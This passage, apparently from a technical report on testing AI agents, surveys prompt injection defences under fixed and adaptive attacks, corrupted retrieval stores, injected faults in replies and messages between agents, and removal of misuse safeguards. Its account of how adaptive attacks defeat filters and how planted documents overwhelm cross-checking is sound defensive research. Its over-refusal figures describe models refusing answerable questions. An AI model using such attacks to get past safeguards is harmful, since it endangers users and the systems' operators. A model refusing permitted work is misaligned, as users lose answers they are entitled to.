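Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this matters, using ten defences and five models. Their automated attacker learned only whether its attempts succeeded. These are the success rates against four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model:

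| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A tester using only the fixed attack would have ranked PIGuard first of the four and DRIFT second. Under the adaptive attack, DRIFT is well ahead and PIGuard falls behind ProtectAI. The fixed attack did better against some weak defences because Ma and colleagues required each adaptive text to differ from the known texts it started from. A tester should run both attacks and report the worse result.

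*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence. On one small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers with far greater resources, and none proved robust.

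An "adaptive" attacker can be adapted to different things. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models but had not adjusted to Opus 5 itself. The 0.56% figure may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve, although 200 attempts per scenario is more than many real attackers could make unnoticed.

A failed adaptive attack may also prove nothing about a model's robustness. *RAISED* (2026) trains models to resist hostile tool results, but in most configurations its automated attacker could not improve because it never had a success to learn from. The attack was similar to a fault that never became active. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

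### Where defences act

**Model training.** Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in tool results. OpenAI did this for Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and reports that robustness to indirect attacks in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which makes successful attacks about 18 times rarer. However, the internal tests also use GPT-Red, so Astra may have been well prepared for that style of attack. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate fell only about threefold, though that benchmark measures 15 attempts instead of one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports the share of user tasks completed under attack alongside its attack rates, so readers cannot rule out agent A's kind of security.

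Input filters read each tool result and remove or flag suspicious text before the model acts on it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced every model's completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half when there was no attack, because they also removed harmless content the agent needed. Anthropic's filter lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

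The simplest way to separate data from instructions is to mark tool results as data in the prompt or repeat the user's request after them. Ma and colleagues found marking to be one of the less effective defences, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repetition would withstand an adaptive attacker. Stricter systems, such as CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of information came from and keep untrusted data away from consequential actions. CaMeL gave the best overall protection in *AutoDojo* but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, but Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, so it should be tested independently.

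**Limits on permissions.** Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and then removed the others. This cut the success rate of their fixed attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%. At the shop, an agent answering a question about delivery would have no refund tool to misuse. But the defence cannot help when the legitimate task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. A poisoned description might also influence the choice of tools. Progent, a system that sets rules for tool calls and updates them during the task, reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%, but lowered task completion by up to 7 points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on that model and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Haiku only 0.3% of the time, so a test with that attack alone could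 hardly have shown any benefit to offset the loss.

Developers can combine these measures. In Anthropic's web browsing test, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without its filter and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and in none with both added. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, even before attackers adapt to the safeguards.

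How much protection a defence gives also depends on the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user left the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A hostile entry looks like any other entry on the list, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by restricting the agent to read-only tools on many of the vague requests, which must also prevent it from doing some of what the user wanted.

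Restricting an agent's actions does not stop an attacker who only wants to change its answer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. The agent calls no forbidden tool, and the attack check detects nothing unless the tester has also recorded which hotel the agent should have recommended.

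## Degraded retrieval

A document can mislead a language model without containing any hidden instruction. The shop's returns policy from last year, for example, is clear, relevant and official, but out of date.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. Developers use RAG because a model's training data end at a certain date and do not include private documents such as the shop's policies. A typical RAG system has four stages, and a tester can inject a fault into each.

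| Stage | What it does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Splits documents into passages and keeps them in an index | The index still holds last year's policy |
| Search | Finds the passages closest to the question in wording or meaning | A question about "opened" items misses the rule on "unsealed goods" |
| Ranking | Puts the best matches first | A customer's forum post comes ahead of the policy |
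| Packing | Copies the top passages into the model's prompt until the space runs out | The program drops the passage on opened items |

A store fault can put false text in the prompt, while a search or packing fault usually leaves the answer out. A ranking fault can cause errors even when correct information is available. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in a simulated internet. Six leading models had unrestricted access to true sources but hardly searched any further, so their accuracy fell sharply.

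### Following the loss through the stages

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) recorded the stage at which a system lost each answer. The test used 500 reading-comprehension questions and a store of 20,958 paragraphs.

The program lost some answers before searching, because it cut the paragraphs into pieces and discarded very short ones. This removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with pieces of 80 tokens (words or parts of words), but only three with pieces of 140 tokens.

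Muthyam then replaced each retrieved passage with a random one from the store, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. These are the averages over four configurations:

| Chance of replacement | Right source retrieved | Answer in the prompt | Exactly right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| 20% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| 30% | 56.1% | 54.1% | 33.9% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives 62% or 63% in every row. The model therefore seems to have used the evidence about equally well at each noise level, and the random passages did harm mainly by displacing that evidence. Passages on the question's subject might also have confused the model, but this injector rarely produced any.

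Retrieving more passages did not reliably help. Going from two passages to five raised the share of questions for which the right source was retrieved from 72.6% to 83.4%. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 45.5% with two passages to 48.1% with three, then fell to 36.7% with five. Muthyam suggests that the longer text overloaded the model or was cut off. The software limited the input to 512 tokens, and the prompt put the question after the passages, so if the end of a long prompt was cut off, the model never received the question. That would be a packing fault, which a larger input limit would repair. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is also small and old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

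### RAGStress

Random passages are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested more plausible damage. They turned each of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects into a short reference article that states the question, the four options and the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four types of corruption at three severities (subtle, moderate and obvious). With the clean articles, this made 182,546 documents.

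Suppose an article states that the French Revolution began in 1789, which is option B. The four types would change it roughly as follows:

| Corruption | What the article now states |
|---|---|
| Factual corruption | The correct answer is C, 1799 |
| Numeric typo | The correct answer is B, 1798 |
| Relevance poisoning | The correct answer is B, 1789, followed by a few sentences about French wine |
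| Contradiction | The correct answer is B, 1789, followed by a claim that it is C, 1799 |

The paper describes relevance poisoning in one place as replacing the article's content with filler and in another as adding filler to it. The results fit the second description. Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.0% of questions correctly with the poisoned articles but only 42.3% without documents, so the articles must still have contained the answers.

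All the documents sit in one index, each labeled with the type and severity of its corruption. To test one kind of corruption, the search program filters for documents with that label. The index and search method stay the same across tests, and only the documents differ. Building a separate index for each test could have changed the search results for unrelated reasons.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under each of 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. The conditions were the 12 corruptions, clean articles only, no documents, and all versions mixed together. Each search returned five articles, and the prompt contained no warning about errors and no instruction to distrust the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

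| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
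| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean articles, all five models score within 1.4 points of each other, so a test on clean documents would have shown almost no difference between them. To compare their robustness, Yang and colleagues first calculate how far each model falls from its clean score:

- Qwen3-32B: 100.0 − 29.9 = 70.1 points
- Claude Opus 4.6: 99.7 − 74.7 = 25.0 points

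The paper calls the 45.1-point difference between the two losses the resilience gap. Greater knowledge does not explain the gap, since Qwen scored 4.5 points higher than Opus without documents. However, part of it may come from a difference in software, because the two Claude models ran in a service that combines retrieval and answering, while Qwen received its documents from a separate search step.

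Severity mattered much less than type. Scores with subtle and obvious factual corruptions differed by at most four points. Moderate contradictions harmed four of the five models more than subtle or obvious ones did. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. No human checked the severity levels, so this pattern may reflect how Haiku interpreted the word "moderate".

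### Worse than no retrieval

Under factual corruption, all five models scored lower than they did with no documents. Opus lost 3.9 points, while Qwen lost 53.2. With contradictions, every model except Opus also scored lower than it did without documents.

Retrieval can still be worthwhile if corrupted articles are rare. If the system retrieves a factually corrupted article for a share *s* of questions and clean articles for the rest, Qwen's accuracy is 100 − 70.1*s*. This stays above its 83.1% accuracy without retrieval as long as *s* is below 24%. The limit is 84% for Opus and 79% for Llama. Llama is easily misled, but its accuracy without retrieval is so low that even an unreliable store helps. This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but in a clinic some would be worse than others.

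Every model did far better with the mixed store than under factual corruption, even though about 79% of the texts retrieved from the mixed store were corrupted. This is probably because the mixed store holds 13 versions of the article for each question. Seven of them (the clean one, three with typos and three with filler) still support the right option, three support both a right and a wrong option, and three support the wrong option alone. With several versions in the prompt, the model can often follow the majority. With the filter on, the store has one article per question, so nothing in the other four retrieved articles contradicts a false statement.

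The shop's store is more like the filtered one. It has only one returns policy, so if that is wrong, no other document contains the correct one. A tester who corrupted a random share of the store and reported the average would miss this case. The mixed test also hides differences between models. Sonnet 4 and Qwen are less than a point apart there, but 22 points apart under factual corruption.

### What the benchmark leaves out

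Models get no credit for reporting a problem in the multiple-choice format. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), where models could decline to answer, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the inconsistency in every task with contradictory evidence and abstained. Its 51.0% result under contradiction in RAGStress may therefore include cases where it would have reported the conflict if the format had allowed it.

The multiple-choice format also makes numeric typos look safer than they are. The article still names the right option, so the model can choose it even if the number beside it is wrong. The shop's questions have no options, so changing "30 days" to "60 days" changes the answer. Many exam answers also contain no number to corrupt, so the fault may often have been inactive.

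*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this second problem in a smaller experiment. When the injector had to alter a number in all three retrieved passages, it succeeded in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no suitable number. In an earlier version of the study, a rounding rule turned a request for zero corrupted passages into one, so the supposedly clean baseline was corrupted too. Fasolino found the mistake, reran the experiment and withdrew several conclusions.

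Yang and colleagues built their articles from the questions, so the search program could find them unusually easily, and each article stated its answer more plainly than most real documents do. A single model wrote all the corruptions, and two of the five models tested belong to its family. The models had probably also seen the exam questions in training, which would raise their scores when they answered without documents. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5. Yang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare systems and types of damage rather than predict failure rates, and its figures are best used that way.

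### Should a model overrule its documents?

RAGStress counts an answer as right if it matches the exam key. In a working system, the right response to bad evidence is less obvious. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, define it by what the model knows without documents:

| | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer or are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer |
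| The model does not know the answer | Gives the right answer | States that the answer is not available |

Nine models were tested on 6,000 questions about finance, economics and public policy. The share of responses that followed this rule ranged from 42% to 57%. Seven of the nine models scored lowest on altered documents.

Part of this poor result comes from the prompt, which told the models to answer strictly from the documents and to return "no such info" if the question was unrelated to them. Suppose a model knows a company's revenue, and the tester has deleted that figure from the document. The model should give the figure according to the definition, but the prompt requires it to reply "no such info", which the test would score as a failure. The document alterations only removed or reworded information, so they did not test how models respond to a deliberately false statement.

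*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets the opposite standard, that a model should abstain whenever the documents are insufficient, even if it could answer from memory. No system can meet both standards. In Fasolino's experiment, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs without documents. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it abstained in all 147. That fully meets the stricter standard but fails RARE's on every question the model could have answered from memory.

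Telling a model to trust its documents also makes it more likely to follow false ones. When the injector altered one passage, 36% of the previously correct answers became wrong or turned into refusals. The share rose to 54% with two altered passages and 72% with three.

The better standard depends on which source is more likely to be correct. The shop's model cannot get the current return period from its training, so overruling the policy would be a guess. It should follow the document, and the shop should check the document by other means. For a question about a well-known historical date, what the model learned in training may be more reliable than a random web page. The tester should write the chosen standard into the pass condition before running the test.

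She also needs questions for which the documents and the model's memory give different answers. Otherwise, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out, a correct answer does not show whether the model used the documents.

### Abstaining

Telling a model to abstain works well when evidence is missing but much less well when the evidence is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different passages. In the misleading condition, one passage had a false name or date in place of the answer, and the other four did not contain the answer. The correct response was to abstain.

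| Method | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No advice about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if its answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstains if a second model finds that a passage contradicts its memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

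When the evidence was missing rather than false, models with the simple instruction answered at most 1% of the questions. The instruction covers whether there is enough information to answer, but not whether it is true, and a passage with the wrong name contains enough to answer.

The test is demanding because the models could answer from memory only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition. In most cases, they could not have worked out what was wrong from either their memory or the passages.

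Comparing with memory is safer than the simple instruction, but it withholds many more answers based on good evidence. If retrieval returns a misleading passage for 50 of every 1,000 questions and good passages for the other 950, the memory comparison would stop about 14 more answers based on false evidence and withhold about 436 more based on good evidence. Some of those 436 would have been wrong, but Setiawan found that this method rejected half of the answers known to be correct.

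Larger models also have difficulty refusing selectively. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models on documents with defects such as contradictions and missing facts. The best refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single document and 47.4% of cases with several. A refusal counted as correct only if it named the right defect, so these figures understate how often the models noticed a problem. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

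A tester therefore has to measure both invented answers and mistaken refusals. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only invented answers. Reducing refusals can also increase unsupported claims. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, a new prompt cut one model's mistaken refusals from 27 to 7 but raised the number of answers with unsupported additions from 28 to 55.

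### Cross-checking and provenance

A system can compare several documents instead of relying on the model's memory. The mixed store in RAGStress gives an idea of the benefit. Qwen scored 81.6% with that store and 29.9% when its only article on the question was factually corrupted.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) builds this comparison into the system by drawing several small subsets of the retrieved texts and combining them in a way that limits the influence of false texts. In its default test, the search returns eight texts, one of them poisoned, and each subset contains three. Of the 56 possible subsets, 35 (62.5%) contain no poisoned text.

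An attacker can try to overturn that majority by planting many documents. The planted texts must match the question closely enough for the search to return them, and they must support the attacker's answer convincingly. According to Setiawan, an earlier attack with five planted texts per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. If all five appeared among eight results, only one of the 56 possible three-result subsets would contain no planted text. Cross-checking also fails when several honest sources have copied the same mistake.

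Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who changed it, does not depend on a majority. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) recommends checking it before a document enters the store. In its tests, a keyword search exposed the system to 19% adversarial content. Ranking the results with a language model protected the system better but took much more computing power.

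RAGStress labels every corrupted article, so it shows the most that provenance checks could help. Filtering out all of these articles raised accuracy to at least 98.6%, compared with 74.7% to 95.0% in the mixed store. Real records contain dates, authors and version numbers, but no label that marks a document as false, so the shop's version check can catch last year's policy only if the version number is right. A tester can check this by storing last year's text under this year's number and seeing whether any part of the shop compares it with the policy that the support team approved.

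## Faults in model calls and messages between agents

False documents and failed tools affect a language model through its input, but faults can also affect the model's reply after it is generated. Most products call the model over a network, so a reply can arrive late, empty or cut off. In a product with several agents, one agent's output becomes a message to the next, and that message can also get lost or damaged.

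### Altering the model's reply

AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, injects faults into the connection between an agent and its model. It sends each request to the real model and changes the reply before the agent receives it, without modifying the agent's code. It logs both the original and the altered reply so the tester can check that the fault became active.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Possible natural cause |
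|---|---|---|
| Error | A server error | Overloaded provider |
| Timeout | A timeout | Network congestion |
| Empty | A reply with no content | Provider's safety filter |
| Truncated | A reply cut to 30% of its length | Length limit, lost connection |
| Corrupt | Garbled characters | Encoding error |
| Schema | Data or a web page in the wrong format | Faulty proxy |

Each fault can affect either the text of a reply or its tool call. It can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or with a 30% chance on each call. These options give 48 combinations. Another 17 settings vary the fault's position in the run or imitate more complex failures, such as a cache that returns an old reply.

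The table shows how many percentage points four systems lost in pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, averaged over the fault settings. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves at the first attempt.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
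| AutoGen (writes and runs code in a loop) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In these figures, the ranking differs between the four models, although it is the same for all of them according to the project's website. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but the second most with the other three, and only MapCoder kept the same place, last, with all four. A fifth system, the single agent Mini-SE, lost just 0.87 points, but on a different set of tasks.

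Truncated and empty replies did more harm than errors and timeouts. The client usually retries after a server error, but it may accept a truncated reply as complete. In MapCoder, a planner writes a plan, a coder turns it into a program and a debugger repairs the program. If the coder receives only the first 30% of the plan, it may implement only that part, and the debugger may then repair a program that cannot solve the task. A single early fault lowered a pipeline's pass@1 by up to 84 points. Existing diagnostic methods identified truncation correctly only 4.3% of the time.

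A fault that raises no error isn't necessarily harmful. The AgentChaos documentation describes faults that alter a reply's content or format as the most dangerous in practice, yet garbled text lowered scores by less than 7 points. A model can probably work out the meaning of text with some damaged characters, which it can't do when the text is missing.

The comparison with crashes also depends on how the injector produces them. In the documentation's sample log, the injected server error appears as text in the field that normally holds the model's answer. If the client receives that text with a success code, it will not retry and will treat the error as an odd-looking answer. A tester should check how her client handles the injected error before comparing the two kinds of fault.

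The six basic faults do not include fluent but wrong answers. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) produces these by having a second language model rewrite an agent's output. The second model may replace a verified fact with a plausible false one, or delete the word "likely" from a guess. These faults are closer to how models really fail, but they depend on the rewriting model, so the tester should save every altered text and reuse it.

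### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into three agents: a planner that decides what to look up, a worker that calls the tools, and a checker that approves or rejects the refund based on the worker's evidence. The checker never sees the order, so it depends entirely on the worker's message.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of faults in messages between agents, based on 31 standards and earlier studies. It separates the cause of a fault from what the receiving agent observes. A message can be late, missing, altered in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, out of date or out of order, or it can break the agreed format. The taxonomy lists consequences separately, such as a forgotten constraint or a workflow that times out.

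Causes and symptoms need separate lists because they do not match one to one. Of 3,600 runs with faults at the network level or below, 36% produced no recorded symptom in the messages. The same fixed delay led to a late message in 58% of runs and a timeout in 42%. Duplicating network packets did not duplicate messages, but automatic retries did. A tester who wants the checker to receive a message twice should therefore copy the message, not the packets.

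In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues intercepted messages after the sender wrote them and before the receiver read them. In clean runs, messages passed through the same interceptor unchanged. The experiment covered 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, with three models and three group structures. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 became active, and 80.2% of the runs with active faults failed.

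How visible a failure was depended on the fault. When the worker's evidence was late or never arrived, every failure gave an immediate sign among the runs with complete detection records. When the evidence's meaning had changed, 26% of failures gave no immediate sign, compared with 76% when part of the evidence was missing. This fits the AgentChaos result for truncated replies.

However, the pass condition was strict. Some tasks required the delivered evidence to support the final answer, and a run on one of them failed despite a correct answer because three evidence fields were missing. That standard suits a shop that must document its refunds, but it would overstate the harm in a product where only the answer matters.

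### Aligning a clean run with a faulty one

When a group of agents fails, testers can rarely tell from the final answer which message caused the problem. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records runs in a form testers can compare. It stores each run as a trace, a tree of timed entries called spans. One span covers the whole task and contains the phases of the work. Each phase contains the agents' steps, and each step contains its model calls, tool calls and messages.

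In the paper's small example, a planner calls a model and sends the plan to a coder, which also calls a model. The tester records a run without a fault, then repeats it with a rule that, for instance, cuts the planner's message short. The span for that message keeps its place in the tree but carries labels that name the fault and the rule. Both traces store a hash of each message, a short code that changes if the text changes. Starting from the labelled span, the tester can follow the two traces forward to find the first message, tool call or answer that differs. She has to do this herself because the tool does not yet automate it.

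Clean runs also differ from one another, so the first difference between a clean run and a run with the fault may not be caused by the fault. The tester can replay the stored replies up to the injection point, or record several clean runs and look for differences that appear only with the fault. If she gives the traces to a diagnostic program, she must first remove the fault labels.

The tool's validation shows why runs without injected faults need to be compared with each other. Seyedghorban and colleagues injected a one-second delay and measured the extra running time. In ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, delaying one model call added 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message added 59. The medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds. The paper attributes the slowdown to a cascade through later steps. But a delay does not change the text that any agent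 reads, so unless it triggers a timeout, it should add about one second. A few unusually long runs may explain most of the remaining increase. Comparing two sets of runs without injected faults would have shown how much the running time varies without any delay.

### Chains, hierarchies and second routes

Zhou and colleagues compared three structures for a group of agents. In the sequential structure, messages pass from a planner to a worker, then a verifier, then a decision agent. In the hierarchical structure, a supervisor gives the task to a worker and checks the evidence itself. The flat structure is the sequential one with an added direct link from the worker to the decision agent. With injected faults, the flat structure succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

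Most of this gap comes from where the faults were injected. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent but not the copy on the direct line. When the fault came earlier, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat structure succeeded in every run when its second route was intact and in none when the fault reached both routes.

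The timing of a lost message mattered as well. These are the success rates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on website administration tasks that it had completed without a fault:

| Structure | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In the traces, the difference comes from whether the worker was still working when the data was lost. In 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost tool result, the worker was still navigating the site. It received a later table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the evidence was lost instead, the worker had already finished, and no run contained another tool call.

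*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) seems to contradict the ranking, since faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5 points in its hierarchical groups, 10.5 in its flat groups and 23.7 in its chains. But its hierarchies include an evaluator that reads several agents' answers to the same subtask, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' study has a single worker. Whether correct information can reach the final decision by another route therefore matters more than what the structure is called. A loop can also provide such a route, and Jia and colleagues report that designs which send work back for revision neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

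A second route did little against silent failures, which made up 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults, but hardly helped with incomplete or altered evidence. Correcting those faults required the receiver to check the evidence and have the worker fetch it again, because forwarding another copy of the corrupted evidence repeated the error.

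### When voters share a model or an input

Several agents can answer the same question and take the majority answer instead of passing work along. Voting helps only if they tend to make mistakes on different questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model judge the outcomes of events that people had bet on. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. The models often failed on the same question because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

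Adding voters does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of the gap comes from giving weak models an equal vote, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was usually among the votes, but majority voting did not always select it.

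Copies of one model with one prompt are likely to be worse still. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models such a group using a probability ρ that all members are right or wrong together. If ρ is 0.5 and each agent is wrong 20% of the time, even a huge group will be wrong about 10% of the time. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar lower limit on the error rate in their own mathematical model. They also find that allowing for shared errors predicts the results of 28 real models much better than assuming independence.

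At the shop, three checkers might vote on a refund requested on day 45. If all three read last year's policy, they will probably all approve it, even if they run on different models. The tester should run two tests, one with the old policy in a single checker's input and one with it in the store that all three use. If the group passes only the first test, voting protects it from an error in one checker's input but not from an error in the shared store.

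### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies Byzantine faults, in which a member of a group may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Classical theory guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, which means at most two out of seven. Zheng and colleagues report that groups of language-model agents stayed reliable with six faulty members out of seven, and attribute this to the agents' scepticism towards wrong messages.

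The faulty agents, however, ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and were not told to deceive, while the sound agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. On ten arithmetic word problems, between 63% and 71% of all the agents' first answers were correct, so the faulty agents must have been right at least 57% of the time, even if the sound agent got every problem right. The traditional agents in the comparison could not revise their answers, so a large faulty majority was bound to win.

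On ten questions about safe and unsafe requests, the weaker agents did much worse, and the structure of the group mattered more. The group answered nine questions correctly when the sound agent was at the centre of a star, one when a faulty agent was at the centre, and two when the agents were arranged in a chain. These figures are rough because each task had only ten questions, but they don't support a general claim that language-model agents tolerate faulty agents in their group.

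Zheng and colleagues then weighted each answer by the agent's confidence. When they estimated confidence from the model's internal activations, the group answered every question correctly in every structure, although only one agent in seven had been right at first. This was possible because the estimator had learned from examples of right and wrong answers, and they had chosen questions that the stronger agent would usually know. Confidence weighting could not correct the answer of three checkers that had all read the wrong policy.

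The agents' self-reported confidence was much less useful on the safety questions, where the group got only two to four out of ten right. A hostile agent could also claim to be certain. To test for that, the shop's tester should write her own hostile agent and instruct it to argue for one specific wrongful refund, report full confidence every time and tell different colleagues different things.

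## Switching off misuse safeguards one at a time

Safeguards against misuse can fail together, much as three checkers who read the same wrong policy will probably approve the same wrongful refund. Misuse means using a model to cause serious harm, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack. Developers usually use several safeguards to prevent it, and a tester can find out how much each one contributes by switching it off.

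### The usual layers

| Layer | What it does | How a tester can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Use a version of the model with less of this training |
| Input classifier | Screens each request before the model answers | Let every request through |
| Output classifier | Screens each reply before or while the user receives it | Let every reply through |
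| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across a user's requests | Withhold the account's history |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model, and for what | Give a test account the rights of a verified user |
| Enforcement | Ends sessions, suspends accounts or alerts the police | Leave flagged test accounts open |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, reports that developers typically combine several misuse safeguards. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a tester cannot undo that without training another model.

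The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards by purpose in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A layer-removal test can easily miss the value of maintenance, because nothing changes on the first day after a developer stops updating a classifier.

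Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others still stop the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that this approach is universally recommended but rarely with an estimate of how much protection each layer adds. It then shows that if the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. This calculation depends mainly on the layers failing independently, which a tester can check.

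### Eight versions of one product

Suppose a chatbot has an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier. The tester prepares 1,000 requests that the developer's rules forbid the model to fulfil, and sends them to different versions of the chatbot.

| Design | Versions to test | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on | 1 | How often harmful replies reach the user | Which layer stopped the rest |
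| Each layer removed in turn | 3 | Whether the other two make up for the loss | Whether two layers duplicate each other |
| Each layer alone | 3 | Each layer's own miss rate | How far the misses overlap |
| All combinations | 8 | Overlap, duplication and the bare model's behaviour | How the layers would do on new requests |

With three layers, the first three designs cover seven of the eight combinations, so the tester only has to add the version with no safeguards. With six layers, they cover 13 of 64, and running every combination may be impractical.

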